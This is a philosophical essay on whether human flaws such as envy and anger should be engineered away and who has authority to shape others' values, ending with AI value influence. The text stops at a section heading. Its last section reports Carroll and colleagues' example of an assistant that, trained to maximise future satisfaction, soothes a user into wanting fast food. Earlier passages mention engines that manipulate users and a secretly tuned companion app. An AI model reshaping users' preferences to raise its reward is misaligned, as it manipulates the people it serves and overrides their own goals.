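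These errors don't show that people have no real flaws. We find Cartwright's diagnosis monstrous because we are confident that contempt for other people is a real flaw. But in both cases experts attributed a defect to mistreated people and paid little attention to what those people said about themselves. Activists had to disrupt the association's annual meeting before psychiatrists gave them a panel to speak on.

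### Apparent flaws worth keeping

In *The Aptness of Anger*, Amia Srinivasan (2018) argues that anger can be a fitting response to the world even when it does the angry person no good. Anger, unlike disappointment, involves seeing something as a wrong. It is apt only if someone has done wrong and the angry person knows about the wrong, is angry because of it, and is angry in proportion to it. Lifelong fury at a friend who lied about liking your cooking, for example, would be out of proportion.

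People often tell the victims of injustice that anger will only make things worse. Srinivasan compares this to an unfaithful lover who says, "you shouldn't get angry because it's just going to make me cheat more". That may be true, but it doesn't address whether the anger is justified. Bigots avoid the same issue when they say that a woman is angry because she is shrill, or a black man because he is a thug. They give a supposed cause of the anger and ignore the reason for it, as Cartwright did with the desire of enslaved people to be free.

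Srinivasan gives a reason to keep anger even if it does more harm than good. She imagines someone who knows about every injustice and always acts rightly, but feels nothing about it. She thinks this person lacks something, much as we would if we knew that a piece of music was beautiful but could not feel it. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum objects that anger involves a wish for the offender to suffer, and so is never apt. Srinivasan replies that someone whose friend has betrayed them may only want the friend to recognise what she has done. Paytas (2022), in *Aptness Isn't Enough*, accepts that there is something rational about seeing wrongs accurately, but argues that we should abandon anger anyway.

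Srinivasan accepts that giving up apt anger may sometimes be worth it, though she insists it is a sacrifice. That seems right for a particular quarrel or campaign. Giving up the capacity for anger is a much larger sacrifice, because nobody knows what they will have reason to be angry about in ten years. A pill that reduced anger across the board would dull a person's response to injustice as well as to minor annoyances.

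Other apparent flaws may be part of an attractive character. In *Moral Saints*, the philosopher Susan Wolf (1982) describes a person whose every action is as morally good as possible, and says she is glad that neither she nor the people she cares about most are like that. Someone who is always feeding the hungry or raising money for Oxfam has no time to read Victorian novels or play the oboe. A sarcastic wit conflicts with sainthood more directly, because it requires some resignation about human vice, while a saint has to look for the best in everyone. Wolf considers the reply that saints put us off only because they make us uncomfortable about our own failings. She agrees that our selfishness is no argument against them, but argues that wit and skill are good qualities and that a life without any such qualities is missing something.

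Adams (1984), in *Saints*, answers that the people we think of as saints were rarely dull. Carbonell (2009), in *What Moral Saints Look Like*, gives the example of Paul Farmer, a doctor who took no salary, built a clinic in rural Haiti and treated thousands of the world's poorest patients. He was also funny and sharp-tongued, bribed soldiers at checkpoints, and one Christmas gift-wrapped a six-pack of beer for a homeless alcoholic patient. Farmer is a good counterexample to the claim that saints must be bland. His example should also worry designers, because anyone who built a saint from a list of virtues would probably omit his sarcasm and would certainly not include giving beer to an alcoholic.

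But this debate gives no reason to keep envy or cruelty, since the qualities Wolf defends are flaws only by a very strict standard.

A trait can also be useful in one environment and harmful in another. A sweet tooth may have helped people survive when food was scarce, but it makes them ill when sweet food is always available. Frazier's jealousy-free community would struggle if it ever had to compete with its neighbours.

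John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) suggests why a society might want many kinds of people. Since nobody knows in advance which ways of living are best, Mill wanted people to try different ones, and he wanted varied characters to have free scope as long as they did not injure others. A town where everyone is agreeable may have nobody willing to tell the council that a bridge is unsafe. Mill also thought that people act badly because their consciences are weak, not because their desires are strong. If so, a drug that weakened their desires would treat the wrong problem. However, the value of variety is a reason to have both blunt and tactful people, but not a reason to have people who poison others.

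Michael Sandel and G. A. Cohen object to the impulse to improve people. In "The Case against Perfection" (2004), Sandel argues that parents who choose their children's traits show a desire for mastery and lose their openness to whatever life brings. In *Is human enhancement intrinsically bad?* (2021), Kudlek finds the claim that enhancement reveals a bad character unconvincing. The claim fits some cases better than others. A parent who selects a child for musical talent may want too much control, but it would be odd to say that a woman who is trying not to resent her sister wants mastery.

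In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen (2011) defends a bias towards keeping valuable things, even when something more valuable could replace them. We can value something as the particular thing it is or because of its relation to us. Cohen adds that we should accept some things as given. A woman married to a stubborn man would not exchange him for a stranger with a better character. But she might be delighted if he became slightly less stubborn, since she would still have the same husband. In *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013) conclude that Cohen's view supports no sweeping objection to enhancement and may favour enhancements that preserve people's valuable features.

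### The reversal test applied to envy

In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) suspect that much opposition to enhancement comes from status quo bias, an irrational preference for something because it is how things are now. They cite a survey in which Californian electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Of those who already had a very reliable supply, 60.2% chose to keep it and 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that a second group had. In the second group, 58.3% preferred to keep their own service and only 5.8% wanted the more reliable one.

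The reversal test is meant to expose status quo bias. If someone thinks it would be bad either to reduce or to increase a trait, they have to explain why the present amount is best. If they can't, we have reason to suspect bias. On a graph of how good the consequences are at each strength of the trait, small changes in both directions make things worse only if the present strength is at a peak. Most points on a curve are on a slope, so it would be a surprising coincidence if people were already at a peak.

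Someone might oppose reducing envy, the tendency to resent the good fortune of others, because envy drives ambition. By that reasoning, more envy should give us more ambition, yet hardly anyone would want a tablet that made everyone 10% more envious. So the defender of envy has to claim that people now have just the right amount. Bostrom and Ord discuss several ways to argue for such a claim.

One argument for keeping human flaws is that evolution has already found the best level of each trait. This argument works well for the size of the heart relative to the body. It works for envy only if envy has the same role and trade-offs as it did in the Stone Age, evolution had time to find the best level, and what was good for reproduction then is good for people's lives now. At least two of these conditions probably don't hold. Our ancestors could compare themselves with the people around them,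 whereas phones now show people the holidays and promotions of thousands of others. Envy could also have helped people have more children while making them miserable.

A defender of envy might argue that reducing it would be disruptive, since firms that motivate their staff with sales rankings would need to find another method. But they would have to do this only once, and people would benefit from being less envious for the rest of their lives.

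A better argument for keeping human flaws is that removing them is risky. Nobody knows what else would weaken along with envy, and people might lose some of their ability to notice unfair treatment. Bostrom and Ord reply that uncertainty favours the present state only if the expected losses outweigh the expected gains. Whether they do depends heavily on the method. A woman who tries exercises to reduce her envy can stop if she finds that she no longer cares about her work, but nobody could stop a permanent treatment given to a whole population.

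Bostrom and Ord also propose a double reversal test, which they illustrate with intelligence but which can be adapted to envy. A pollutant gets into the water and makes everyone more envious, so people take a treatment that permanently lowers envy by the same amount. Years later the pollutant is about to wash away, which will leave people less envious than they are now. If no one should add more of it to keep envy at its current level, then being less envious seems to be an improvement, and the treatment seems worth having even if there had never been a pollutant. Bostrom and Ord intend this only as an argument about consequences, so it doesn't show that a government could put the treatment in the water without asking people.

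Differences between people are also a problem for the defender of envy. If one sister is much more envious than the other and their lives are otherwise similar, they can't both have the ideal amount. But Bostrom and Ord concede that the test is less decisive about large changes, because a peak is more likely to lie within a wide range than a narrow one. So the test gives some support to making people a little less envious, but much less to Frazier's plan to abolish envy.

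### Which defences survive

Mill passes the reversal test easily, because he thought society had too little variety and wanted more. Bostrom and Ord say that Sandel may pass as well, since he seems to think parents already have too much influence over their children. Wolf passes only in part. If different goods compete for our time, the best life probably falls short of sainthood, but that doesn't show that most of us are already good enough, since someone could give a good deal more to Oxfam and still have time for other pursuits, such as playing the oboe.

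Srinivasan's defence of anger survives because it depends on whether anger fits the wrong that provoked it, not on the total amount of anger. Making an accurate thermometer read five degrees higher or lower would make it worse, and there is nothing biased about saying so. Similarly, a general increase or decrease in anger would spoil its fit. But anger can already fit badly. Srinivasan and Law (2026), in an interview also called *The Aptness of Anger*, discuss voters who are angry about real economic hardship but blame migrants for it. So her argument supports keeping the capacity for anger without defending everyone's present habits of anger.

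A defender of envy could use this argument, because envy may sometimes alert people to an unfair advantage. But if the sister earned her promotions, the envy does not correspond to any wrong.

Cohen openly favours what already exists, so he can't fairly be accused of doing so unknowingly. Bostrom and Ord count a preference for the status quo as bias only if it is irrational, and Cohen has given reasons for his. But those reasons apply only to valuable things, and people disagree about whether a supposed flaw is valuable. Defending envy as only human fails outright, because the same defence would justify whatever amount of envy people happened to have.

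Clarke (2016) argues that the reversal test is useful in fewer cases than Bostrom and Ord suppose, and that they overlooked one way of answering it.

### Does an evolved origin discredit a trait?

Some people defend traits such as envy as natural, but being natural doesn't justify a trait, since cruelty and cheating may also have helped our ancestors reproduce. Others dismiss traits like envy as relics of the Stone Age. Philosophers call a more sophisticated form of this argument evolutionary debunking.

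Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, explain evolutionary debunking with an example. If you believed baobab trees were native to Australia, and then discovered that someone had given you a pill designed to make you believe this, the belief might still be true, but you would no longer have any good reason to hold it. Debunkers think natural selection resembles the pill, because it shaped our values without tracking moral truth. Local debunking arguments target particular values, such as the belief in retribution, while global ones target a whole domain, such as morality. Moral anti-realists, who think moral truths depend on what people think or want, can't simply ignore these arguments. On some anti-realist views, it counts against a value if people would drop it on learning where it came from.

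The envious woman has some reason to distrust her feeling that her sister's success is a loss to her, because natural selection could have produced that feeling whether or not she loses anything. But this local argument doesn't show that the feeling is mistaken, let alone that she would be better off without the disposition behind it. A disposition can be useful or good whatever its origin, as parental love is.

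Debunking can also undermine the judgment that a trait is a flaw. Our disapproval of envy may have evolved much as envy did, perhaps because groups held together better when their members disapproved of it. A designer who accepted a global debunking argument would have no grounds for calling anything a flaw. Vavova, in *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision*, argues against debunkers that either evolution gives us no good reason to worry about our moral beliefs, or it does and we can correct them.

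Dale and Saad, writing about which values AI systems should serve, warn that a system might apply debunking too widely. A system that learned to reject prejudice against other species because that prejudice grew out of tribalism might also reject the belief that friends and family matter, which may have similar origins. Human designers could make the same mistake. A trait's origin may be a reason to re-examine it, but to tell whether it is a flaw, they would still have to look at how it affects people and whether it responds to anything real.

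### Removing, governing, or changing the setting

Even if a trait does harm, a designer has alternatives to removing it, such as helping people control how they act on it or changing the setting that makes it harmful.

The setting was plainly the problem in the two mistaken diagnoses. Enslaved people needed freedom, and gay people needed others to stop persecuting them. Changing the setting can also help with real flaws. A firm worried about envy among its staff should stop publishing sales rankings before it offers anyone a pill to reduce envy. But people can't always wait for their surroundings to improve, and a firm can't remove some causes of envy, such as a sister's success.

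Srinivasan and Law describe how non-violent political movements have helped people govern their anger. Participants could still be angry, but they learned to stay outwardly calm even when someone was assaulting them, and to direct their anger at those responsible for the injustice. This takes a lot of training and is much easier in a group than alone.

Asking people to control a trait can also be an excuse for not changing their circumstances. Srinivasan says victims suffer "affective injustice" when they have to choose between responding fittingly to a wrong and protecting their own interests. An employer who bullies his staff and then pays for them to take an anger management course adds this injustice to the bullying.

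The case for removing a trait is strongest when the trait does harm in almost any setting, is never an appropriate response to the situation, and is unwelcome to the person who has it. Someone who takes pleasure in other people's pain, and hates this about himself, might spend his whole life controlling it. If a safe treatment could remove the trait, it is hard to see what he would gain from continuing to struggle.

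Few traits are so clearly flaws. Where there is doubt, even someone who sees no value in the freedom to do wrong has a reason to try removal last, because removal can destroy the evidence that it was a mistake. Cartwright's advice visibly failed, because enslaved people kept running away. If he had had a drug that worked, they would have stayed without complaining, and he would have taken this as proof that they had been ill.

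## Who has the authority to decide what others should become?

Even if Cartwright had found a real flaw in the people he diagnosed, he would have had no right to treat them for it on their owners' orders. Knowing what would make people better does not give anyone the standing to change them. Frazier simply asserted that his community had that standing. The best-known argument against giving anyone such power over humanity as a whole is in *The Abolition of Man* (1943), three lectures by the literary scholar and Christian writer C. S. Lewis.

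### Birds and poultry-keepers

Lewis argues that what we call humanity's conquest of nature is some people's power over other people. His examples are the aeroplane, the radio and contraception. Buying a flight does not make a passenger stronger, because the airline can refuse to sell him the ticket. Other people can use aeroplanes to bomb him and radio to feed him propaganda. Contraception lets people now alive decide who will live after them. In a 2024 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith objects that selling someone a flight is hardly power over them in the way that bombing them is, but he accepts that new tools often give some people new ways to dominate others.

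Lewis then extends the argument across generations. Each generation shapes the next and resists some of what its parents intended. He imagines one generation learning to give its descendants any character it liked, through breeding, treatment before birth and an education based on perfect psychology. Everyone born afterwards would be weaker, however wonderful their machines, because someone else would have already decided how they would use them. Those decisions would be made by a few hundred people within that one generation, whom Lewis calls the conditioners.

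Educators had planned to mould children long before this. Lewis mentions that John Locke wanted them to have leaky shoes and no turn for poetry, and he thanks real mothers, nurses and children for being too obstinate to go along with such schemes. The conditioners would have methods that worked, but Lewis thought their new attitude to values mattered more. As a moral realist, he thought some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks or wants. He called this moral order the Tao, a name borrowed from Chinese, and believed that all the great traditions of East and West recognise it. The Tao determined what sort of person teachers in the past should produce, and they had to obey it themselves.

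Lewis gives the example of a Roman father who tells his son that it is sweet and seemly to die for his country. The father believes this, so he is giving his son the best he has. A modern teacher might instil the same sentiment while thinking it an illusion, because the survivors find brave young men useful. Lewis compares the father to a grown bird teaching its young to fly, and the teacher to a poultry-keeper, who makes birds one way or another "for purposes of which the birds know nothing". Grown birds also fly, but a poultry-keeper doesn't share the fate of the hens. The contrast doesn't depend on how gentle the method is, since a poultry-keeper may be very kind to the hens.

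Lewis argues that the conditioners would have no standard for choosing which values to produce. They can't consult their sense of duty, because they have to decide whether people should go on having one. As he puts it, "Duty itself is up for trial: it cannot also be the judge." They can't simply aim at the survival of the species either, because they also have to decide whether anyone should care about that. Once they have explained away every motive that was supposed to be more than a feeling, they are left with whatever they happen to want, which depends on their heredity, their digestion and the weather. Lewis doesn't assume that they are wicked. Some of their impulses may be kind, but they would have no reason to prefer the kind ones, so everyone else's happiness would depend on luck.

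Lewis argues that instincts, such as an instinct to preserve the species, cannot give morality a more scientific basis, because they conflict and we cannot use a further instinct to decide which to follow. He thinks reformers who try this keep the traditional duties they like, such as those to posterity, and drop others, such as justice, without being able to say why. He does accept moral reform that comes from within a tradition, which he compares to the way a great poet changes a language by using it well. He contrasts this with a theorist who might want to rewrite the language's spelling for the convenience of commerce.

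C. S. Lewis objects to the conditioners both because they have no reason for what they choose and because nobody else can question or stop them. Either problem can occur without the other. A learned king may have excellent reasons for his laws and still answer to no one, while an elected council answers to voters but might choose the town's motto by drawing lots.

### With and without moral truths

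Carlsmith takes Lewis seriously because he thinks people alive today, with the help of advanced AI, could end up in much the same position as the conditioners. He considers Lewis's argument first assuming that moral realism is true, then assuming that it is false.

Lewis is right that if moral realism is true and the conditioners don't believe it, they may get morality wrong, and with so much power a mistake could ruin the lives of everyone who comes after them. Carlsmith also identifies a subtler worry, that even conditioners who happened to do the right thing would see themselves as imposing their own preferences rather than obeying a law that binds them as well as their subjects. He expects Lewis would still call them tyrants.

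In that case, their subjects seem to have no grounds for complaint. A nurse who treats her patients honestly, but sees honesty as only a personal preference, has not wronged them. A shared standard is still useful because people can appeal to it. A pupil can tell a teacher that a punishment is unfair, and a teacher who cares about fairness has to answer. But the appeal works whenever the teacher accepts the standard, whether or not it holds independently of what anyone thinks.

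Knowing the truth about values would not entitle anyone to impose it. Carlsmith remarks that Christians need not endorse inquisitions, and he denies that the existence of true values would make it acceptable to brainwash people into holding them. Confidence in a moral order can make people more willing to use force. Cartwright, for example, thought he was respecting God's design. Lewis could reply, correctly, that the abolitionists drew on the same traditions and understood them better, but the slave owners were just as sure of their own understanding.

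Lewis says that without "a dogmatic belief in objective value" we cannot conceive of a rule that isn't tyranny. Carlsmith points out that this may give us a reason to hope that moral realism is true, but no reason to think it is. If it is false, a ruler who believes in it is no less of a tyrant, and the belief makes the tyranny harder to notice.

Lewis's argument would also condemn far too many people. If only the Tao separates teaching from conditioning, then without it the Roman father is conditioning his son whatever he tells him, and so is the friend who persuades a meat-eater to care about animals. Carlsmith agrees that there is a real difficulty. If two people disagree about what ultimately matters, and there is no truth for them to find, it isn't obvious how persuading someone differs from altering their brain. Anti-realists could limit themselves to showing people what follows from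 values they already have, but this may not work for small children, whom Carlsmith describes as somewhere between a lump of clay and a fully formed agent. He thinks adults remain partly clay too, and that friends, lovers and artists shape one another all the time.

Carlsmith tries to resolve the difficulty by arguing that Lewis's idea of tyranny is too broad. He imagines a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Alice, who wants only paperclips. You can divert it to another button that will create Bob, who loves joy and beauty and will be glad to exist. If you do, you have influenced the values of the future, but you have not broken into Alice's house and rewritten her brain. Carlsmith follows the philosopher Derek Parfit in thinking that most choices affecting future generations are like this one, because they change which people will exist. He also doesn't think Bob is a slave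 just because you foresaw what he would choose. Bob's values were caused, as everyone's are, but he can still deliberate for as long as he likes and then do what he cares about most.

This is a good answer to the charge of slavery, but it doesn't give Bob's designer a right to design everyone. Bob approves of his values, but the brainwashed philosopher Beth approved of hers too. Carlsmith mentions a dictator who fills the future with happy copies of himself, all loyal to his regime. The dictator hasn't altered any existing person's mind, and the copies act as freely as Bob does, yet he has made sure that nobody will ever oppose him. The distinction also helps little with upbringing, because the eight-year-old a teacher wants to make honest already exists.

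Carlsmith is more successful against the claim that the conditioners would have nothing to guide them. A woman able to make all of humanity love cruelty could refuse because she loves kindness and doesn't want a cruel world. Lewis would object that she can't rely on her kindness, since it is one of the values she is deciding whether to keep. But she is using her current values to choose between values that people might have later, just as someone might refuse a drug because it would make them crave more of it. Being able to change a value doesn't stop anyone from holding it. Lewis's picture of rulers governed by their digestion therefore fits only people who have stopped caring about anything else, and a theory about the nature of morality seldom makes people stop caring.

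But the woman's good reasons don't oblige anyone else to accept her decision. Others may love different things, and she hasn't asked them. So Lewis's complaint about unchecked power holds whether or not there are moral truths, although he presents tyranny as the result of denying them.

Carlsmith agrees that anti-realists still have to work out which kinds of influence are acceptable. He thinks it matters how the influence works and whether people consent to it, understand what they are getting into, and are free not to take part. He is happy for others to try to change his moral views with thought experiments, but not with gradient descent, the procedure engineers use to adjust an AI model's inner workings during training.

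Carlsmith doesn't always insist on consent. In one example, a Nazi is about to kill five children, and your only weapon is a dart containing a drug that will permanently make him kind. Carlsmith thinks you may use the dart, since you would be justified in shooting the Nazi dead. He would take a very different view of using the drug on a law-abiding neighbour who stacks boxes of paperclips in her garden, however odd her values. Preventing the murders is what justifies the dart, so the example supports an authority to stop violence but not to improve people.

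Carlsmith concludes that people can shape future values deliberately, well and without tyranny, but that our civilisation is nowhere near ready to do so on the scale that AI might allow. He grants that leaving those values to nature is less likely to create relations of domination than letting rulers shape them. But natural causes also produced smallpox and dementia, and if cautious people withdraw, others will go on trying to shape the future.

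### Can the child answer back?

Jürgen Habermas also objects to one generation designing the next, but he locates the harm in the relationship between them. In *The Debate on the Ethical Self-Understanding of the Species*, the central essay of *The Future of Human Nature* (2003), he discusses parents who would choose their children's genetic traits. He rejects the comparison, made by defenders of such choices, to hiring tutors or paying for training camps. A girl whose parents make her practise the violin can argue with them at fifteen and give it up. If they selected her genes for musical talent, they have also placed an expectation on her, but she can't dispute it with them in the same way, and Habermas calls it "one-sided and unchallengeable".

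Habermas's argument doesn't assume that genes determine what a genetically designed child will do. When she learns what her parents did, she may see her body as partly something they made, and feel less like the author of her own life. She may also find it harder to regard herself as their equal. Habermas makes an exception for preventing disease, because a doctor can reasonably presume that the future patient would consent. He admits that people might get used to being designed and say "so what?", as they got used to learning that the Earth is not the centre of the universe. But he thinks it can still be wrong to treat a future person as a means to someone else's ends.

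In *Genetic intervention and the parent-child relationship*, McConnell (2010) replies that parents and children have never been in equal positions. No child can swap roles with their parents, however the child was conceived. Teachers and doctors also have unequal roles with their pupils and patients without being morally superior to them. Upbringing can be as hard to undo as genes. McConnell recalls that John Stuart Mill's acquaintances thought he was a "made" man, who could only repeat the opinions stamped on him, until they heard him discuss Wordsworth and Byron.

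McConnell also accuses Habermas of status quo bias for judging what parents do much more strictly than what they fail to do. If parents give their daughter an excellent memory and she wishes they hadn't, Habermas counts this against them, but he doesn't if they decide not to and she wishes they had.

According to Metapsychology's review of *The Future of Human Nature*, Habermas accepts that some ordinary parenting is objectionable for the same reason as genetic design, such as training a small child so intensively for professional tennis that she is ill-equipped to do anything else. This shifts the objection from genes to closing off a child's future, and makes it stronger. A child deserves the chance to question what adults have tried to make of her, and genetic design is only one way to deny her that chance. A boy who grows up with a companion app secretly tuned to make him agreeable might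 have even less chance than a girl given genes for musical talent, because he may never find out that anyone wanted him to be agreeable.

### Parents and teachers

Parents have authority partly because somebody has to bring up a child. Their authority doesn't depend on being right about values, since they disagree widely about those. Parents usually care about their own children more than anyone else does, and they see the results of their mistakes firsthand. Their power also has limits that the conditioners' power would not. Grandparents, friends and schools influence children in other ways, and children grow up and leave. Because there are so many parents, their mistakes tend not to push a whole generation the same way.

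Teachers have a narrower authority, which parents and the public give them for particular purposes. Lewis wrote his lectures partly to attack a school English textbook that encouraged pupils to think that calling a waterfall sublime merely describes the speaker's feelings. Parents who bought the book expected it to teach grammar, but it taught amateur philosophy instead. Lewis compared this to a boy coming home from the dentist with his teeth untreated, having heard the dentist's opinions on bimetallism. Even if the dentist was right, nobody sent the boy there to learn about bimetallism. People who buy a writing tool to help them finish sentences could make the same complaint if it changes their opinion of the death penalty.

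### The state

States run schools, fund museums and can require people to do things, so philosophers have argued for decades about whether they should promote particular ways of living. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls argued that free people reasoning in good faith will go on disagreeing about religion and the good life. He concluded that when a state uses its power to settle fundamental political questions, it should rely on reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept. Rawls thought the state could still shape character by encouraging tolerance and fair dealing, which people with different ways of life need in order to live together, but it could not promote piety or ambition on the ground that a pious or ambitious life is better.

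Joseph Raz defended perfectionism, the view that some ways of living are better than others and that institutions may promote them. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argued that a good modern life is one people choose for themselves from a range of worthwhile options, and that governments should help keep those options available. He did not think governments should force people into good lives, because coercion would damage the autonomy that makes such lives good. A government that followed Raz might pay for classes on dealing with envy, but it could not make anyone attend.

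In *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011), Jonathan Quong objected that even voluntary schemes tend to be paternalistic, steering people for their own good. If a government subsidises opera tickets instead of giving citizens the money, it seems to assume that they would have spent it badly. A perfectionist can reply that some subsidies imply no such insult, since many people may want an opera house to exist but not pay for it unless others do. Perfectionists also point out that citizens disagree about justice as well as about the good life, so disagreement can't rule out policies based on a view of the good life while allowing those based on a view of justice. Quong answered that people who argue about justice can still share basic premises, such as that citizens are free and equal, whereas people who disagree about how to live may share no premises at all.

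Quong's worry applies more strongly to shaping character than to subsidizing opera. A government that sets out to make its citizens less envious has judged them defective, while one that subsidizes something they already enjoy implies little about their faults. Still, the two sides agree more than they seem to, since neither would allow the state to alter people without asking them. Moral realism doesn't settle the question, because someone can believe there are truths about how to live and still not want officials to enforce them.

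China's government has given a much more direct answer. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require those who provide or use such services to uphold "core socialist values" and to respect social morality and ethics. The measures exempt developers who do not offer these services to the public in China. The twelve official values include prosperity, patriotism, integrity and friendliness, so they cover personal character as well as politics. The measures regulate what AI systems produce and do not require companies to change their users, but people who regularly consult a system that upholds certain values may well come to share some of them.

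The rule's defenders can argue that every chatbot favours some values, that a government which publishes its list is more open than a company which doesn't, and that a firm in California has no better claim to guide Chinese citizens. These are fair points against foreign companies, but they don't establish the Chinese government's authority. Few people object to integrity or friendliness, but one party decides what the words mean, and citizens can neither vote it out nor campaign freely against its list. The rule clearly fails Rawls's test. It would probably fail Raz's too, because he wanted people to have many worthwhile ways of life to choose from, and some of those would involve rejecting socialism.

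### Choice engines

A state might instead help people to get what they themselves want. In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein (2026) proposes that the law authorise or require "choice engines", AI systems that help people make better choices. An engine could tell a car buyer which models suit her, correcting for missing information and for biases that lead people to harm their future selves. She would still be free to buy something else, which Sunstein says would preserve her autonomy and respect her dignity. He also warns that badly informed or self-interested people might take control of these engines, or that the engines might manipulate their users, and he wants legal safeguards against both.

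In *Brave new world?*, Sunstein adds that choice engines might "nudge or require" consumers to take account of costs they impose on others. A requirement goes further than a nudge, but it is easier to justify to people who disagree about the good life. The state can limit pollution because it harms the neighbours, without taking a view on what sort of person the driver should be.

Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* argues that the greatest danger of a choice engine, an AI system that advises people on their decisions, is that it works. The institute, which trains and funds people who build AI, criticizes Sunstein for considering only half of Mill's defence of free choice. Sunstein takes Mill to have defended free choice because people know their own circumstances best, a reason that weakens once an AI system knows those circumstances better. But Mill also thought that people develop their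 judgment by making choices, as they develop muscles by using them. Someone who accepted the engine's advice on every important decision for ten years might no longer be able to tell when she should refuse it, even though she would still have the right to.

As evidence, the essay cites an experiment in which school students who used ChatGPT scored 48% higher on practice work but 17% lower in an exam they took without it. In the same experiment, a version of the chatbot designed to give hints instead of answers largely avoided the lower exam scores. So AI assistance can weaken people's abilities, but how much depends on its design. The students were learning mathematics, though, which may not be much like learning what to care about.

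Not every choice builds character. Comparing car insurance does little to make someone wiser, and hardly anyone is worse for leaving it to a friend. Raz thought that one person has legitimate authority over another if following that person's directives would help the other act on reasons that already apply to them. But he made an exception for matters where it is more important to decide for oneself than to decide correctly. That exception covers choosing a husband or a religion, but clearly not car insurance. Choosing a career may be somewhere in between.

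Cosmos Institute's other main objection is harder to answer. The engine is supposed to steer people towards what they would choose if they were well informed and free from bias, but somebody has to decide what counts as a bias. The essay begins with a person who eats sensibly all day, then loses control at ten in the evening. Perhaps the person is weak in the evening, or perhaps too strict during the day. Treating the evening biscuits as a mistake assumes that the daytime judgment is right. The person may agree after years of the engine's advice, but that would not prove the assumption correct. *Freedom, Experiments of Living, and the Knowledge Problem*, a review of Sunstein's book *On Liberalism*, makes a criticism that rests on the same problem. The review finds a tension between his support for Mill's experiments in living and a state that seeks to determine what is objectively good for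 its citizens. This may sound unfair because Sunstein wants people to judge by their own standards, but a definition of bias can easily include an official's idea of a good life.

The designer could reduce the problem by letting users say which of their habits they regard as mistakes and letting them change their answers later. The engine would then get its authority from the person it advises. But it would be less helpful to people who have never thought about which of their habits are mistakes, and they may be the people the designer most wants to help.

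### Companies

For now, companies decide how most AI systems behave, and some publish descriptions of the conduct they want. Their authority comes mainly from their customers, who agree to use a product and can stop. But people who agree to use a companion app haven't thereby agreed to become more forgiving, and leaving may be harder than it looks. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, recall that social media platforms presented themselves as neutral until everyone's friends were on them and leaving had become hard. They think AI companies could repeat this, because aims such as "helpful, honest, and harmless" sound uncontroversial, but each company decides what they mean.

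Some people in the industry want AI to do more for its users' characters. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), a group that includes employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, want systems that actively support human flourishing. They compare current safety work to a psychology that studied only mental illness and taught little about living well. They acknowledge that their proposal could become paternalistic, and they distinguish "consented guidance", in which users authorise a system to help them live up to their own higher goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else sets the goals.

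This distinction gives the right answer for the woman who asks for help with her envy. It is less helpful for the many users who never change the settings. Somebody has to decide what an assistant does for people who haven't said how, or whether, they want to flourish, and that will usually be the company. Laukkonen and colleagues want many centres of oversight, and want communities as well as individuals to be able to set a system's goals. That would spread the power more widely, but a community can also impose its goals on members who don't share them.

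### The public

Perhaps the public should decide. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried this in an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. Constitutional AI is a training method in which a model criticises its own answers against a written list of principles. The organisers asked about a thousand Americans to propose and vote on principles, then trained a model on the resulting list. Only about half of it overlapped with the list Anthropic had written, so asking the public made a difference. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale say the only such participatory effort they could find was limited to US citizens.

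The participants had influence but little authority, because Anthropic chose whom to ask and what to do with the answers, and could have ignored them. A vote among Americans also can't represent users in Kenya or Brazil. Even a fair vote of everyone in the world would give the public authority over only some things. People who share a technology can reasonably vote on whether it should tell the truth, much as they vote on traffic laws, but it doesn't follow that a majority may vote to make their neighbours humbler.

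Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale re-analysed PRISM, a survey that asked 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers from 75 countries to describe in a few sentences how an AI system should always behave. They sorted the answers by the values mentioned and found that the trait people rejected most often was being "influential". Of those who mentioned it, 265 people (18% of participants) opposed it, 12 wanted it and 5 had mixed views. Some wrote that AI should leave decisions to humans. Others wanted it to be neutral, but those who named a bias they disliked named different ones, such as a "woke/liberal" outlook or a "white male eurocentric" one.

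Eighteen per cent is a lot for an open question that didn't mention influence, since most of the values people requested came up in fewer than a quarter of answers. But the researchers put answers about bias in the same category, so some of the 265 people counted there may have wanted only accurate facts. The coding also required judgment, and two people who independently coded a sample agreed only moderately.

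Some participants even asked for moral influence. One wanted AI to "encourage people to care about others", and another wanted it to guide everyone in a good way. The researchers classified these answers as helpfulness and love. People may well dislike influence in general but welcome it when it favours values they already hold. If so, a survey that asked about each value separately would find more support. For now, companies can't assume from the answers that users have agreed to let AI change their values.

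We can't survey people who don't exist yet. Lewis anticipated this problem when he wrote that even under a world government, power over nature would mean the power of majorities over minorities and of earlier generations over later ones. Carlsmith similarly says that coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal to have AI act on what humanity would want if it were wiser, still gives control to the preferences of people now alive. Ordinary democracies partly make up for this by letting later voters undo what earlier ones did. If a parliament adds patriotism to the school curriculum, the pupils can vote to remove it when they grow up. If it instead gave every child a treatment that made them permanently patriotic, they could still vote to end the treatment, but hardly any of them would want to.

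## What goes wrong when a system serves preferences it can change?

If a treatment made voters permanently patriotic, they would still get what they voted for. An AI assistant that is supposed to satisfy a person's preferences, but can also change them, can produce a similar result. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget all that and order fast food. The assistant cannot obey both requests. If its makers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health produces more satisfaction than encouraging her to eat well, it will soothe her. Alice ends up truly content with her fast food, though her earlier self would have been horrified.

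Engineers usually avoid the problem by assuming that preferences stay the same. They represent what a person wants as a reward function, which scores each thing the system might do, and they train the system to get the highest total score. This works as long as the system's actions don't change how the person scores things. Carroll and colleagues built a model of what happens when they do.

### A model in which the judge can change

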